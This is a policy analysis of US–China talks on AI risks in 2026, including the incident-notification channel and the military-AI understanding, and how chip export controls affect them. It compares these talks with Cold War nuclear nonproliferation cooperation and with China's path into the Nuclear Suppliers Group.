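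Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory just over two weeks after the Lima meeting, and a year and a half later Sun still treated the nuclear statement as an existing consensus. So the statement survived a serious tightening of the controls, though it required very little of either side.

AI Safety in China describes a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety after the expert talks in Geneva. RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, had warned that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks. Geopolitechs describes that administration as lukewarm about them and more interested in bargaining over chip controls and computing power. This suggests that the controls can displace safety talks even if neither government quits the talks in protest.

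### A protocol or a dialogue?

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". This comes closer to the purpose of an AI nonproliferation regime than any other American statement on the talks. Bessent later listed the talks on AI protocols among the visit's three most important achievements.

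The Chinese government's announcement was vaguer. On 19 May, four days after the visit ended, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but mentioned neither a protocol nor non-state actors. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* correctly presents Guo's remarks as confirmation of the talks, but the remarks did not confirm the talks' purpose.

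Trump was less definite than Bessent. He told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to put them on while the two countries were competing. The Next Web reported that the summit produced no schedule, working group or signed text. The word "protocol" can mean a formal agreement, but it may mean less here, because Bessent was describing a discussion of how to "go forward with best practices".

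At the time, Washington had cleared ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chip, on the condition that sales to China stayed below half of Nvidia's sales in the United States. It still tightly restricted better chips and advanced lithography machines, notes a contributor to the Stanford University DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Bessent, who was in charge of the AI talks for the United States, said he had no knowledge of the H200 approvals and that the Commerce Department decided them, Lawder reports. He therefore did not control what China had asked for in Geneva.

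Chinese experts were open to cooperation but wary of American terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supported sharing incident reports and methods for testing models, but said China would not accept being passively absorbed into compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models and cloud services. This is a problem for Bessent's aim, because a protocol that did not restrict open-weight models would keep very little from non-state actors.

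### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but they were reportedly set for September, four months after it. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump.

Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and Li Chenggang, a trade negotiator, on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a means of communication, not a treaty.

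Diplomats and security officials had led the talks in Geneva. In New York, AI was on the agenda of a meeting between economic officials. Such officials spend much of their time exchanging concessions, but Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc says Beijing has wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than anything else.

The Chinese delegation came anyway. This is good evidence that Beijing will discuss AI risks without first getting relief from the controls, as it did in Geneva. It is weaker evidence of what else Beijing would accept, because He and Li were also there to discuss tariffs and had reason to attend regardless of what Greer said about chips.

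The Chinese account of the meeting was again less detailed than the American one. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from Xinhua, describes candid and constructive exchanges during consultations on trade. Stanciuc notes that Xinhua did not address the American proposal. Li said only that the talks had been "not bad" and had covered AI.

Within a week, though, Beijing accepted a version of the proposal. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published lists of results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes both passages.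 Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same two items in almost the same words. Officials almost certainly negotiated the text, which makes this the best-documented AI agreement of the year.

The two lists differ on the name. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and the White House said that Xi had agreed to use the new term. Xinhua called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is trivial, but it shows how readily Washington says China has agreed to something when Beijing doesn't repeat the claim.

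Xinhua's eight points include two giant pandas but do not mention chip controls. On 28 September, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

Neither government has published rules for the incident channel. Bessent proposed a rough threshold, a national security event, but the published texts refer only to incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. For example, neither text specifies whether or how soon Beijing would have to report that a Chinese company had lost control of an AI agent for an afternoon before shutting it down.

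The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought such steps mattered because they created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating, although the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The same seems true of the AI items.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

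In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also described the incident channel as something they had agreed to establish, which suggests it was not yet running. The Commerce Department filed its rule on remote access on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

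Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI, which he ranked among the trip's major achievements.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later he again referred only to major operations. An armed drone that chose its own target on a battlefield would break the first version of the rule but might be acceptable under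 the second. The narrower version is probably closer to what the leaders discussed, because Bessent used it twice.

Xinhua did not report an agreement on military AI. In its account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent said, but it is a general wish and not specifically about armed forces. Xinhua did report that the two sides had agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, so it was willing to announce agreements from the meeting.

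The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is broader than the Lima statement but less firmly established. Both governments included the Lima commitment in their official summaries, while the evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is mainly an interview with one American official. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

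It is also unclear whether the new AI dialogue held a proper session in November. Xinhua's list had put the next exchange in November, while the White House had said only that it would happen by then. Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, took the White House's wording to refer to the leaders' own meeting. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate expert session.

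Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump said Xi would attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), a Russian report from 5 December. The decisions that seem to have been left for Miami are about tariffs, including what happens to the trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

### How much of a guarantor's work has begun?

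The United States and China have not begun to do together any of the things a guarantor would do: restrain its own developers, withhold chips and weights from others, accept and help run inspections, and punish breaches.

The restraint in the Lima and Shenzhen statements applies to how governments use AI in war. Neither statement would stop a company in either country from training a more dangerous model or publishing its weights. Each government checks its own companies' models to some extent, as China does through its security assessments, but neither has promised the other that it will continue.

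The two governments may have moved backwards on withholding powerful models from non-state actors. In May, Bessent said this was the purpose of the talks, but by September the agreed purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits. The Americans may still have pursued the narrower aim in private, since Nikkei reported before the New York talks that they planned to raise cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents. China has not publicly accepted that aim as the purpose of the dialogue.

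The talks could help soonest with inspection, because inspectors from two countries would need to agree on what counts as a dangerous model and how to test for one. Singer proposes that officials start by comparing ways of organising red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, without revealing how to extract sensitive data or sharing specialised biological knowledge. Shanghai AI Lab has already built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said their results resembled his company's. Exchanging methods would still fall far short of allowing foreign officials into data centres.

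The two governments have not publicly agreed on any penalties. The incident channel has none, so a government that kept quiet about an accident would risk only embarrassment.

### Why talking is easier than enforcing

The two governments can warn each other about accidents without settling their dispute over chips. Xiao Qian, a colleague of Sun's at Tsinghua, worries that one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. That danger grows as relations get worse, so a warning channel is most valuable between rivals. In a September article, Xiao argued that dialogue could not end the competition but could keep it from causing a crisis. Bessent said similarly in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

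The sender of a warning also gives up little, because it decides what to reveal and hands over no chips or models. If the channel proves useless, neither side has lost much.

Joint enforcement would cover the same goods as the export controls. To keep AI chips from terrorists or small hostile states, the two governments would have to share information about the brokers who move chips through Southeast Asia. Some of those brokers may also supply Chinese companies. If so, Beijing would be helping Washington close a route by which American chips reach China. Inspections could also expose smuggled chips. While the controls remain as they are, China would therefore lose some of its own computing power by taking part in joint enforcement.

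The record since 2024 only partly supports this distinction. Joint enforcement has never been tried, so nobody has seen whether the controls would wreck it. The talks resumed in 2026 during a thaw, after Washington had allowed H200 sales and China had suspended its newest rare-earth controls. The November rule is the main test of whether talks can continue as the controls tighten, but Beijing threatened countermeasures only two days before the summit it was hosting. If it means to retaliate by slowing the AI dialogue, that may not show until 2027.

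The controls could also discourage reporting through the incident channel. A Chinese company might have a serious accident with a model running on smuggled Nvidia chips. A full report would help American experts understand what went wrong, but it would also give US officials evidence of an export violation. Unless the two governments agree that Washington won't use incident reports to enforce its chip rules, Beijing will have a reason to leave the hardware out of its reports or not to report at all.

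## How did the United States embargo the Soviet Union and cooperate with it on nuclear nonproliferation?

For most of the Cold War, the United States kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union while working with it to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. This is the best historical evidence that a state can help run a nonproliferation regime while its partner is embargoing it. But the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and could make more without Western help, while China is much less self-sufficient in AI chips.

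### An embargo without a treaty

The United States and its allies coordinated their embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM. They agreed on its framework in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test, and it began work in January 1950. The first seven members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined later in 1950, and Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey had joined by 1953. Spain and Australia joined later, bringing the total to 17.

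COCOM had no treaty and probably no written agreement of any kind, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a chapter of a study for the US Congress. Members worked in secret, partly because publicity might have forced some of them to leave. The United States had a lot of influence at first. It gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion of aid in 1949, when the region's total trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. That influence had gone by the 1970s, but the allies stayed because they too wanted to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc.

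The committee kept three lists:

- The munitions list covered all military items.
- The atomic energy list covered sources of fissionable material, nuclear reactors and their parts.
- The industrial list covered civilian goods that an army could also use, such as computers and jet engines. Members embargoed some of these, limited the quantity of others, and only monitored the rest.

The industrial list caused most of the arguments. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that NATO relied on better technology because it could not match the Soviet bloc's numbers of troops and conventional weapons. One of the criteria COCOM adopted in 1978 covered technology in which the target country was so far behind that it could not catch up within a reasonable time in a war. American officials now justify the chip controls similarly.

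The committee's decisions had to be unanimous. If a French company wanted to sell an embargoed computer to Moscow, France had to ask for an exception, and any other member could block it. In practice the committee approved almost every request. In 1977 it rejected 31 of 1,087, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. Computers made up most of the value of the sales it approved that year, and American companies often asked for the exceptions because they led the world in computers.

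COCOM also restricted sales to China, and during the Korean War it treated China more harshly than the Soviet Union. It kept up this "China differential" until 1957. In 1985 it relaxed the technical limits on sales to China, which then faced looser limits than the Soviet Union. COCOM closed on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the body that replaced COCOM, members agreed to keep using COCOM's lists in their national controls until they could set up a successor.

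### From a treaty to a suppliers' group

In the mid-1960s, the biggest obstacle to a US–Soviet nonproliferation treaty was disagreement over West Germany's access to nuclear weapons. The United States was planning a nuclear-armed NATO force, and the Soviet Union feared anything that would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. According to *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study for the US research organisation CNA, the two governments resolved the dispute between 1964 and 1966 by agreeing to leave NATO's existing nuclear arrangements alone and to deny West Germany nuclear weapons of its own.

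On 24 August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted "identical but separate" draft treaties to a disarmament conference in Geneva, according to a United Nations record. In his *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty* (1967), President Johnson described the two countries as the conference's co-chairmen. The drafts led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The near-identical lists that Washington and Beijing published in September 2026 slightly resemble these drafts, but they don't set limits for other countries as the drafts did.

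The NPT left gaps in the rules on nuclear exports. It required safeguards, meaning inspections and record-keeping by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on exported nuclear material and equipment, but did not specifically cover technology. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

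Secretary of State Henry Kissinger decided to bring the main nuclear suppliers together, approaching Moscow and Paris first. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) shows that American officials took Soviet participation for granted from the start. The Soviet Union exported little nuclear technology but could have become a major seller of the whole range. American officials also noted that Soviet export policy was no looser than their own in any area.

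The United States, Britain, Canada, West Germany, France, Japan and the Soviet Union met in London on 23 April 1975. A memorandum to Kissinger from his aides David Elliott and Jan Lodal reports that the governments generally agreed to make buyers promise not to use nuclear imports for explosives. All except the Soviet Union were also members of COCOM, so while their diplomats met the Soviet Union as a partner in London, their colleagues in Paris met every week to decide which goods Soviet buyers could have.

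By the end of 1975 the suppliers had agreed on guidelines that required buyers to accept safeguards on their imports and protect nuclear material from theft. Suppliers would show restraint in selling plants for enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that can produce material for a bomb. This group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which China joined in 2004. By February 1978 it had 15 participants, including Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, all of which were also under COCOM's embargo.

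France was the most difficult member. It refused to make sales conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, and it told the others that it didn't want a nuclear version of COCOM, according to British archival records cited in *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025). The group stopped meeting in 1978 and resumed only in 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. It is therefore not an example of cooperation that continued through the tensions of the 1980s, although France, an American ally, caused the deadlock rather than the Soviet Union.

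### Joint pressure on other countries

The United States and the Soviet Union also acted together against particular nuclear programmes. In August 1977 Moscow told Washington that South Africa was building a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Washington checked this with its own intelligence and, with its allies, pressed South Africa to stop. South Africa halted the preparations but later built six bombs. William Potter and Sarah Bidgood describe the episode in *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, a War on the Rocks article based on their 2018 book, *Once and Future Partners*.

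Both governments took risks in the South African case. The Soviet Union could have exposed a spy by sharing what it knew, and the United States confronted a government it was siding with in Angola's civil war. Neither had to lift or tighten a trade embargo on the other.

Moscow preferred to keep some of this cooperation quiet. In 1977 it joined Washington in pressing West Germany to revise a nuclear deal with Brazil, but Soviet newspapers didn't report it. Aleksandr Kolbin explains in *Russia-U.S. Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (Orlov and Semenov, eds., 2021) that Soviet leaders did not want poorer countries to see them as "atomic imperialists" who helped the Americans hold others back. China would have the same difficulty as a co-guarantor for AI. Secrecy might help with a single case, but it would be hard to keep a permanent licensing system secret.

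### After the invasion of Afghanistan

After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States tightened its own export controls, and COCOM largely stopped approving exceptions for the Soviet Union. Relations worsened in 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. Later in the decade, COCOM's members began work on a common standard of enforcement after Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway illegally sold precision milling machines to the Soviet Union.

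The two countries kept working together on nonproliferation through much of this period. Soviet and American officials consulted regularly on proliferation problems that worried either side. They also met at the IAEA and at the conferences that review the NPT every five years. The Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev worked with the Americans on the treaty in the 1960s, on nuclear export controls in the mid-1970s, and at the review conference in 1985. *End of an Era* (Bidgood and Potter, 2021) describes a wide-ranging programme of cooperation in the mid-1970s and 1980s despite "basic distrust, political animosity, and military competition".

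Anatoly Torkunov, then a diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington, writes in a preface to Orlov and Semenov's book that congressional aides he had known for years left their office doors open during meetings so that their secretaries could see and hear the discussion. He says the two governments could still work together professionally on nonproliferation.

A tighter embargo did not end the cooperation, though these accounts may describe it a little too favourably. Potter and Bidgood want the United States and Russia to cooperate again, and Orlov and Semenov's book grew out of meetings with the same purpose. The Soviet Union also competed with the United States over countries that wanted nuclear technology. In a 1982 estimate, American intelligence analysts expected Moscow to exploit quarrels between Washington and its friends over their nuclear programmes.

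Later history also supports this. At an NPT meeting in 2018, 24 years after COCOM closed, Potter and Bidgood watched American and Russian diplomats exchange accusations over chemical weapons and broken arms treaties. Russia was under other Western sanctions by then, but the two sides were arguing about much more than trade. Removing the old embargo had clearly not been enough to preserve their cooperation.

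### Why the embargo did not wreck the cooperation

The two policies coexisted even though they covered some of the same goods. Besides machine tools and computers, COCOM restricted reactors and fissionable material through its atomic energy list, and the London suppliers were trying to control the same kinds of goods. The Western allies therefore embargoed the Soviet Union's nuclear industry while asking the Soviets to help police other countries' nuclear industries.

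The United States could embargo the Soviet Union and still cooperate with it on nonproliferation because the Soviet nuclear industry could make its own fuel and weapons material. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb before COCOM existed. The embargo made some Soviet technology worse or more expensive, but it couldn't stop the country from being a nuclear power. Moscow also had nuclear goods it could sell or withhold, so other suppliers needed its agreement to restrict exports.

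Kolbin argues more broadly that cooperation succeeded when both countries could contribute roughly equally, and went less well when their resources were very unequal. But Matthew Bunn shows in Bidgood and Potter's collection that the two countries greatly improved the security of Russian nuclear material between 1991 and 2014, when Russia was much the weaker partner. In that programme, though, Russia was mostly securing its own stockpile with American help. Kolbin's argument is more convincing about restraining third countries, because that requires the partner to have goods or influence of its own.

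The two governments also had a strong shared interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. Political scientists disagree about the source of that interest. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in a 2015 article on superpower collusion, trace it to nuclear-armed allies becoming harder to manage, as France did for Washington and China did for Moscow. They built a mathematical model in which the superpowers must force a few determined states to comply but can do so only if most other states comply willingly. Colluding let the superpowers share this burden without either worrying that the other would take advantage of its restraint.

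In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes the part about allies. He argues that Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and that Washington changed course because Soviet missiles could now hit the United States. Washington could accept sharing control of some nuclear weapons with its allies while the country was safe from attack, but now it wanted as few people as possible to be able to start a nuclear war.

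The agreement that opened the way to the NPT dealt directly with West Germany, which supports Nuti's account of the Soviet side. Both explanations can be partly right, but they have different implications for AI. If Nuti is right, the United States became more willing to cooperate as its lead shrank. That fits poorly with McGuire's argument for maximum pressure.

McDonnell compares the NPT deal with two earlier attempts at cooperation that failed. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other's aircraft photograph its territory, and the Soviet Union refused two weeks later. A pause in nuclear testing began in 1958 but collapsed in 1961, after arguments about whether anyone could detect a hidden test. McDonnell concludes that rivals cooperate more easily when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders think long term, and when cheating is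 hard to hide.

The suppliers' guidelines of the 1970s met the first of these conditions partly because they applied only to exports to states without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could therefore support inspections in Brazil or South Africa without letting Americans into its own weapons plants. In 1955, it had refused Eisenhower's request to open its own territory.

### How far does the comparison apply to AI?

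China could plausibly share the United States' interest in keeping AI-designed biological weapons away from terrorists. An attack could harm both countries, and preventing it would give neither much advantage over the other. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026) similarly argues that cooperation on nuclear weapons would serve the strategic interests of the United States, China and Russia.

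But Julia Macdonald, who also reviewed Coe and Vaynman's article, asks whether a rising power such as China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. China may also have less reason to collude on AI, because countries that copy its open-weight models are customers and potential partners, whereas a nuclear-armed West Germany would have been a direct military threat to the Soviet Union.

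The biggest difference is that US chip controls restrict China's own ability to be an AI power, because advanced chips are the main physical input to frontier AI. COCOM could not do the same to the Soviet Union as a nuclear power. The two cases would be more alike if, in 1968, the Soviet Union had been buying or smuggling much of its weapons material from the West and the Western allies had been trying to stop the supply. Moscow would then have had good reason to suspect that a treaty on nuclear exports was really meant to disarm it.

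The comparison also depends on which regime China is joining. Hendrycks and colleagues propose limits on rogue actors that are fairly close to the London suppliers' work. The inspections in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty are more like Eisenhower's 1955 proposal, which failed. McDonnell advises negotiators to make inspections strict enough to catch cheating in time, but not so intrusive that they become a way to gather intelligence. Beijing would regard inspections that could find smuggled American chips as intelligence gathering.

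### What if China could make enough chips itself?

If China made enough chips of its own, its position would be much more like the Soviet Union's. The controls would still cost it money and slow it down, but they would no longer determine whether it could build powerful AI. It would also have chips to withhold from other countries. Beijing could then support strict limits on exports without increasing its dependence on Washington.

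How many chips would be enough depends on the purpose. China doesn't need to match Nvidia in order to train a powerful model. Take a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's chips in 2026, equal to 88,000 Nvidia H100s. At 40 percent of the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the chips would perform:

88,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

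At that rate, they would reach 10²⁶ operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights, in about 33 days. So in theory, China may already make enough chips to train models that worried the US government in January 2025.

In practice it would be harder, because Huawei has problems with memory and software, and China also needs chips to run models for users. Still, the calculation shows that China is much closer to self-sufficiency at a fixed level of capability than to equality with the United States.

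A fixed number of nuclear weapons can be enough. Britain and France never came close to matching the American or Soviet arsenals, but both remained nuclear powers. The computing power needed for a frontier AI model, by contrast, keeps growing. If Beijing thinks a two-year-old model gives it little security against the newest American one, it will not feel that it has enough chips while the gap stays that large.

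The precedent is therefore strongest for an agreement on specific dangers, such as models that could help someone make a biological weapon. China could meet its own basic needs with domestic chips and still want to stop that ability from spreading. The precedent is much weaker for a treaty meant to settle which country leads in AI, because the chip controls would themselves affect who leads.

The Soviet precedent could also fit China better over time. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 but reached the agreement behind the NPT only in the mid-1960s, after building an arsenal that could threaten the United States. If the chip controls push China to develop its own chip supply, they could eventually make it a more secure partner, while reducing American leverage. But dangerous models could spread widely while both governments waited for China to catch up.

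## How did China go from nuclear and missile supplier to member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group?

In the early 1980s China sold nuclear material without requiring inspections to Argentina, South Africa and even its rival India, and it probably gave Pakistan a design for a bomb. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which the United States and the Soviet Union had helped found. American pressure and rewards did much to bring about this change, but they worked best once Beijing had its own reasons to worry about the spread of nuclear weapons. The same methods achieved far less on missiles, where China never really accepted the need for limits.

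*Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), a doctoral thesis, gives a detailed account of the years up to 2001, based partly on interviews with US and Chinese officials. Medeiros later published a book on the same subject. According to *Reluctant Restraint*, the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of the book, US diplomacy played "a significant and enduring role" in changing China's behaviour.

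| Date | What Washington offered or threatened | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–85 | An agreement to allow trade in American reactors | Joined the International Atomic Energy Agency and promised to require inspections on its nuclear exports |
| 1988 | Licences to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets | Promised to sell no more medium-range missiles to the Middle East |
| 1991–92 | Missile sanctions, then their removal | Said it would follow the main international limits on missile exports |
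| 1992 | Little that was specific | Joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1993–94 | New missile sanctions, then their removal | Promised to export no complete missiles above those limits |
| 1996 | A cut-off of export loans | Promised not to help uninspected nuclear plants |
| 1997–98 | Activation of the reactor agreement and a state visit | Passed nuclear export laws and gave up new nuclear projects with Iran |
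| 2000–02 | A waiver of missile sanctions and new satellite licences | Promised, and later passed, a missile export law |
| 2004 | Support for its application | Joined the NSG |

### A nuclear power outside the rules

Before it tested its first bomb in 1964, China opposed limits on nuclear weapons because it wanted its own. Premier Zhou Enlai argued in 1961 that nuclear war would become less likely if every country had nuclear weapons. In 1968 the People's Daily called the NPT "a big nuclear collusion" between Washington and Moscow. Chinese officials also argued that the superpowers' arsenals drove other countries to seek the bomb, so the superpowers should disarm first.

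China became more cautious about spreading nuclear weapons once it had its own. In 1965 its foreign minister, Chen Yi, called it "unrealistic" to ask China to help make atomic weapons, and China reportedly turned down requests from Egypt and Libya. By the early 1970s senior Chinese officials said openly that they feared a Japanese bomb. American pressure can hardly explain this caution, because the two governments had no diplomatic relations until 1979.

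Chinese companies were much less careful with nuclear materials. The government was cutting support for the nuclear industry, which employed more than 100,000 people and needed foreign currency. The industry sold South Africa 60 tonnes of heavy water, which helps some reactors run on natural uranium and produce plutonium for weapons. India got at least 130 tonnes, and Argentina bought heavy water and enriched uranium. Companies often sold through middlemen and may not have known who the final buyer was, and the government had almost no system for checking.

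Pakistan was different because the Chinese government had a strategic motive for helping it. A nuclear-armed Pakistan would keep India occupied and make it less likely that China would have to choose between fighting India and watching it subdue Pakistan. The two countries probably agreed to cooperate on nuclear weapons in 1976, two years after India's first test. By the early 1980s, according to American intelligence, China had probably supplied a basic bomb design and some highly enriched uranium. Chinese scientists may in turn have learned from Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, which used more advanced technology than their own.

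Missiles brought in more money. In 1988 American officials discovered that China had secretly sold Saudi Arabia about 30 DF-3 missiles, with a range of 2,650 kilometres, reportedly for close to $3 billion. The Saudis had gone to China after Congress blocked their request for American missiles and fighters. The Chinese foreign ministry supported the sale because it hoped Saudi Arabia would drop its diplomatic ties with Taiwan, which it did in 1990.

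### A reactor deal and the first promises

Under US law, American companies could not sell China reactors until the two governments had a nuclear cooperation agreement. China badly wanted one because it was short of electricity, planned to build 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, and regarded American reactor technology as the best available. Talks began in 1981 but soon stalled because China refused to put its nuclear exports under international inspection.

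China changed its position within months of the talks resuming in July 1983. It joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984 and promised to require the agency's inspections on all its nuclear exports. In a White House toast that month, the Chinese leader Zhao Ziyang said that China did not "advocate or encourage" nuclear proliferation. China's next agreements with Argentina and Brazil included the inspection terms it had earlier rejected.

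These promises came into doubt in 1984, when reports emerged that Chinese scientists had recently visited Kahuta, in Pakistan. Beijing described the visit as part of a technical exchange and later said that only low-level officials had gone. The Americans drew up a summary of what they thought China had promised, including that it would give no help to Pakistan's weapons programme. Chinese officials agreed to it orally, according to the American negotiator, but would not sign it.

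The two governments signed the cooperation agreement in July 1985. Congress approved it that December, but only on condition that the president certify China's good behaviour. Ronald Reagan would not certify this, and the agreement went unused for more than 12 years. The offer of reactors had brought China into the IAEA and changed how it sold nuclear goods to most buyers, but it had not outweighed China's interest in arming Pakistan against India. Washington's interests were also divided, since it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

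### Missiles, satellites and a disputed limit

The main international limits on missile exports came from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement that the United States and six allies announced in 1987. Its members agreed to restrict exports of missiles that could carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres. China did not help write these limits, and many Chinese officials thought they were unfair.

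Washington first tried to give Chinese rocket companies another source of income. In Beijing in September 1988, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told Deng Xiaoping that the United States was ready to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites, which would earn China $15 million to $30 million per launch. Deng promised restraint on missile sales and privately assured Carlucci that China would sell no more medium-range missiles to the Middle East. Neither man defined "medium-range", and Chinese companies were already offering two shorter-range missiles, the M-9 and the M-11, to buyers including Syria and Pakistan.

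In June 1989, after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing, President George H. W. Bush banned arms sales to China and stopped satellite licences, although he allowed three satellite exports that December to encourage restraint on missiles. In June 1991 he imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for sending M-11 missile technology to Pakistan. He also blocked further satellite licences and sales of powerful computers.

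Secretary of State James Baker offered to lift these sanctions when he visited Beijing that November. China said it intended to follow the MTCR's limits, confirmed this in a letter in February 1992, and cancelled its sale of M-9s to Syria. Washington lifted the sanctions. Baker told Congress that the promise also covered the M-11, but he later admitted that the two sides had never agreed on this.

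The M-11 had an advertised range of 290 kilometres with an 800-kilogram payload. China argued that the missile was legal because its range was under 300 kilometres. The Americans replied that with a lighter payload of 500 kilograms, it could fly farther than that. In 1994 China accepted the American test, which is based on a missile's inherent capability rather than its maker's description. American chip rules use performance density as a second measure for much the same reason.

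By then the dispute also involved Taiwan. In September 1992 Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to the island, which Beijing regarded as a breach of a 1982 agreement to limit such sales. China had seemed to be keeping its promise to Baker until then, but late that year it shipped crates of M-11 missiles to a Pakistani air base. Medeiros treats the fighter sale as the turning point. The timing supports him, though China already had a contract with Pakistan and might have delivered the missiles anyway.

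The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions in August 1993 and lifted them after China promised in 1994 not to export complete missiles. Chinese companies kept selling parts and production technology, which the promise did not cover. In November 2000 China promised to end this trade and to pass a missile export law. In return, the United States waived some sanctions and agreed to resume processing satellite licences. Less than a year later, before China had passed the law, the United States imposed new sanctions over exports to Pakistan.

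### Why China joined the NPT

The United States had less influence on China's decision to join the NPT than on most of its other nonproliferation steps. Officials in Beijing had been discussing membership since about 1988. They saw that it would add few obligations, because China had already promised to do most of what the treaty required of a nuclear-weapon state. The United States and the Soviet Union had begun to reduce their arsenals, which weakened the old argument that the superpowers should act first. Developing countries close to China had also joined, so it was harder to call the treaty a conspiracy against them.

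Some Chinese writers also argued that the treaty would help keep Japan and Taiwan from building a bomb. In 1990 Zou Yunhua, an arms-control expert in the Chinese military, wrote that the treaty had defects but had restrained countries close to acquiring nuclear weapons. The nuclear industry had a commercial reason to support joining, since membership might help revive the reactor agreement with the United States.

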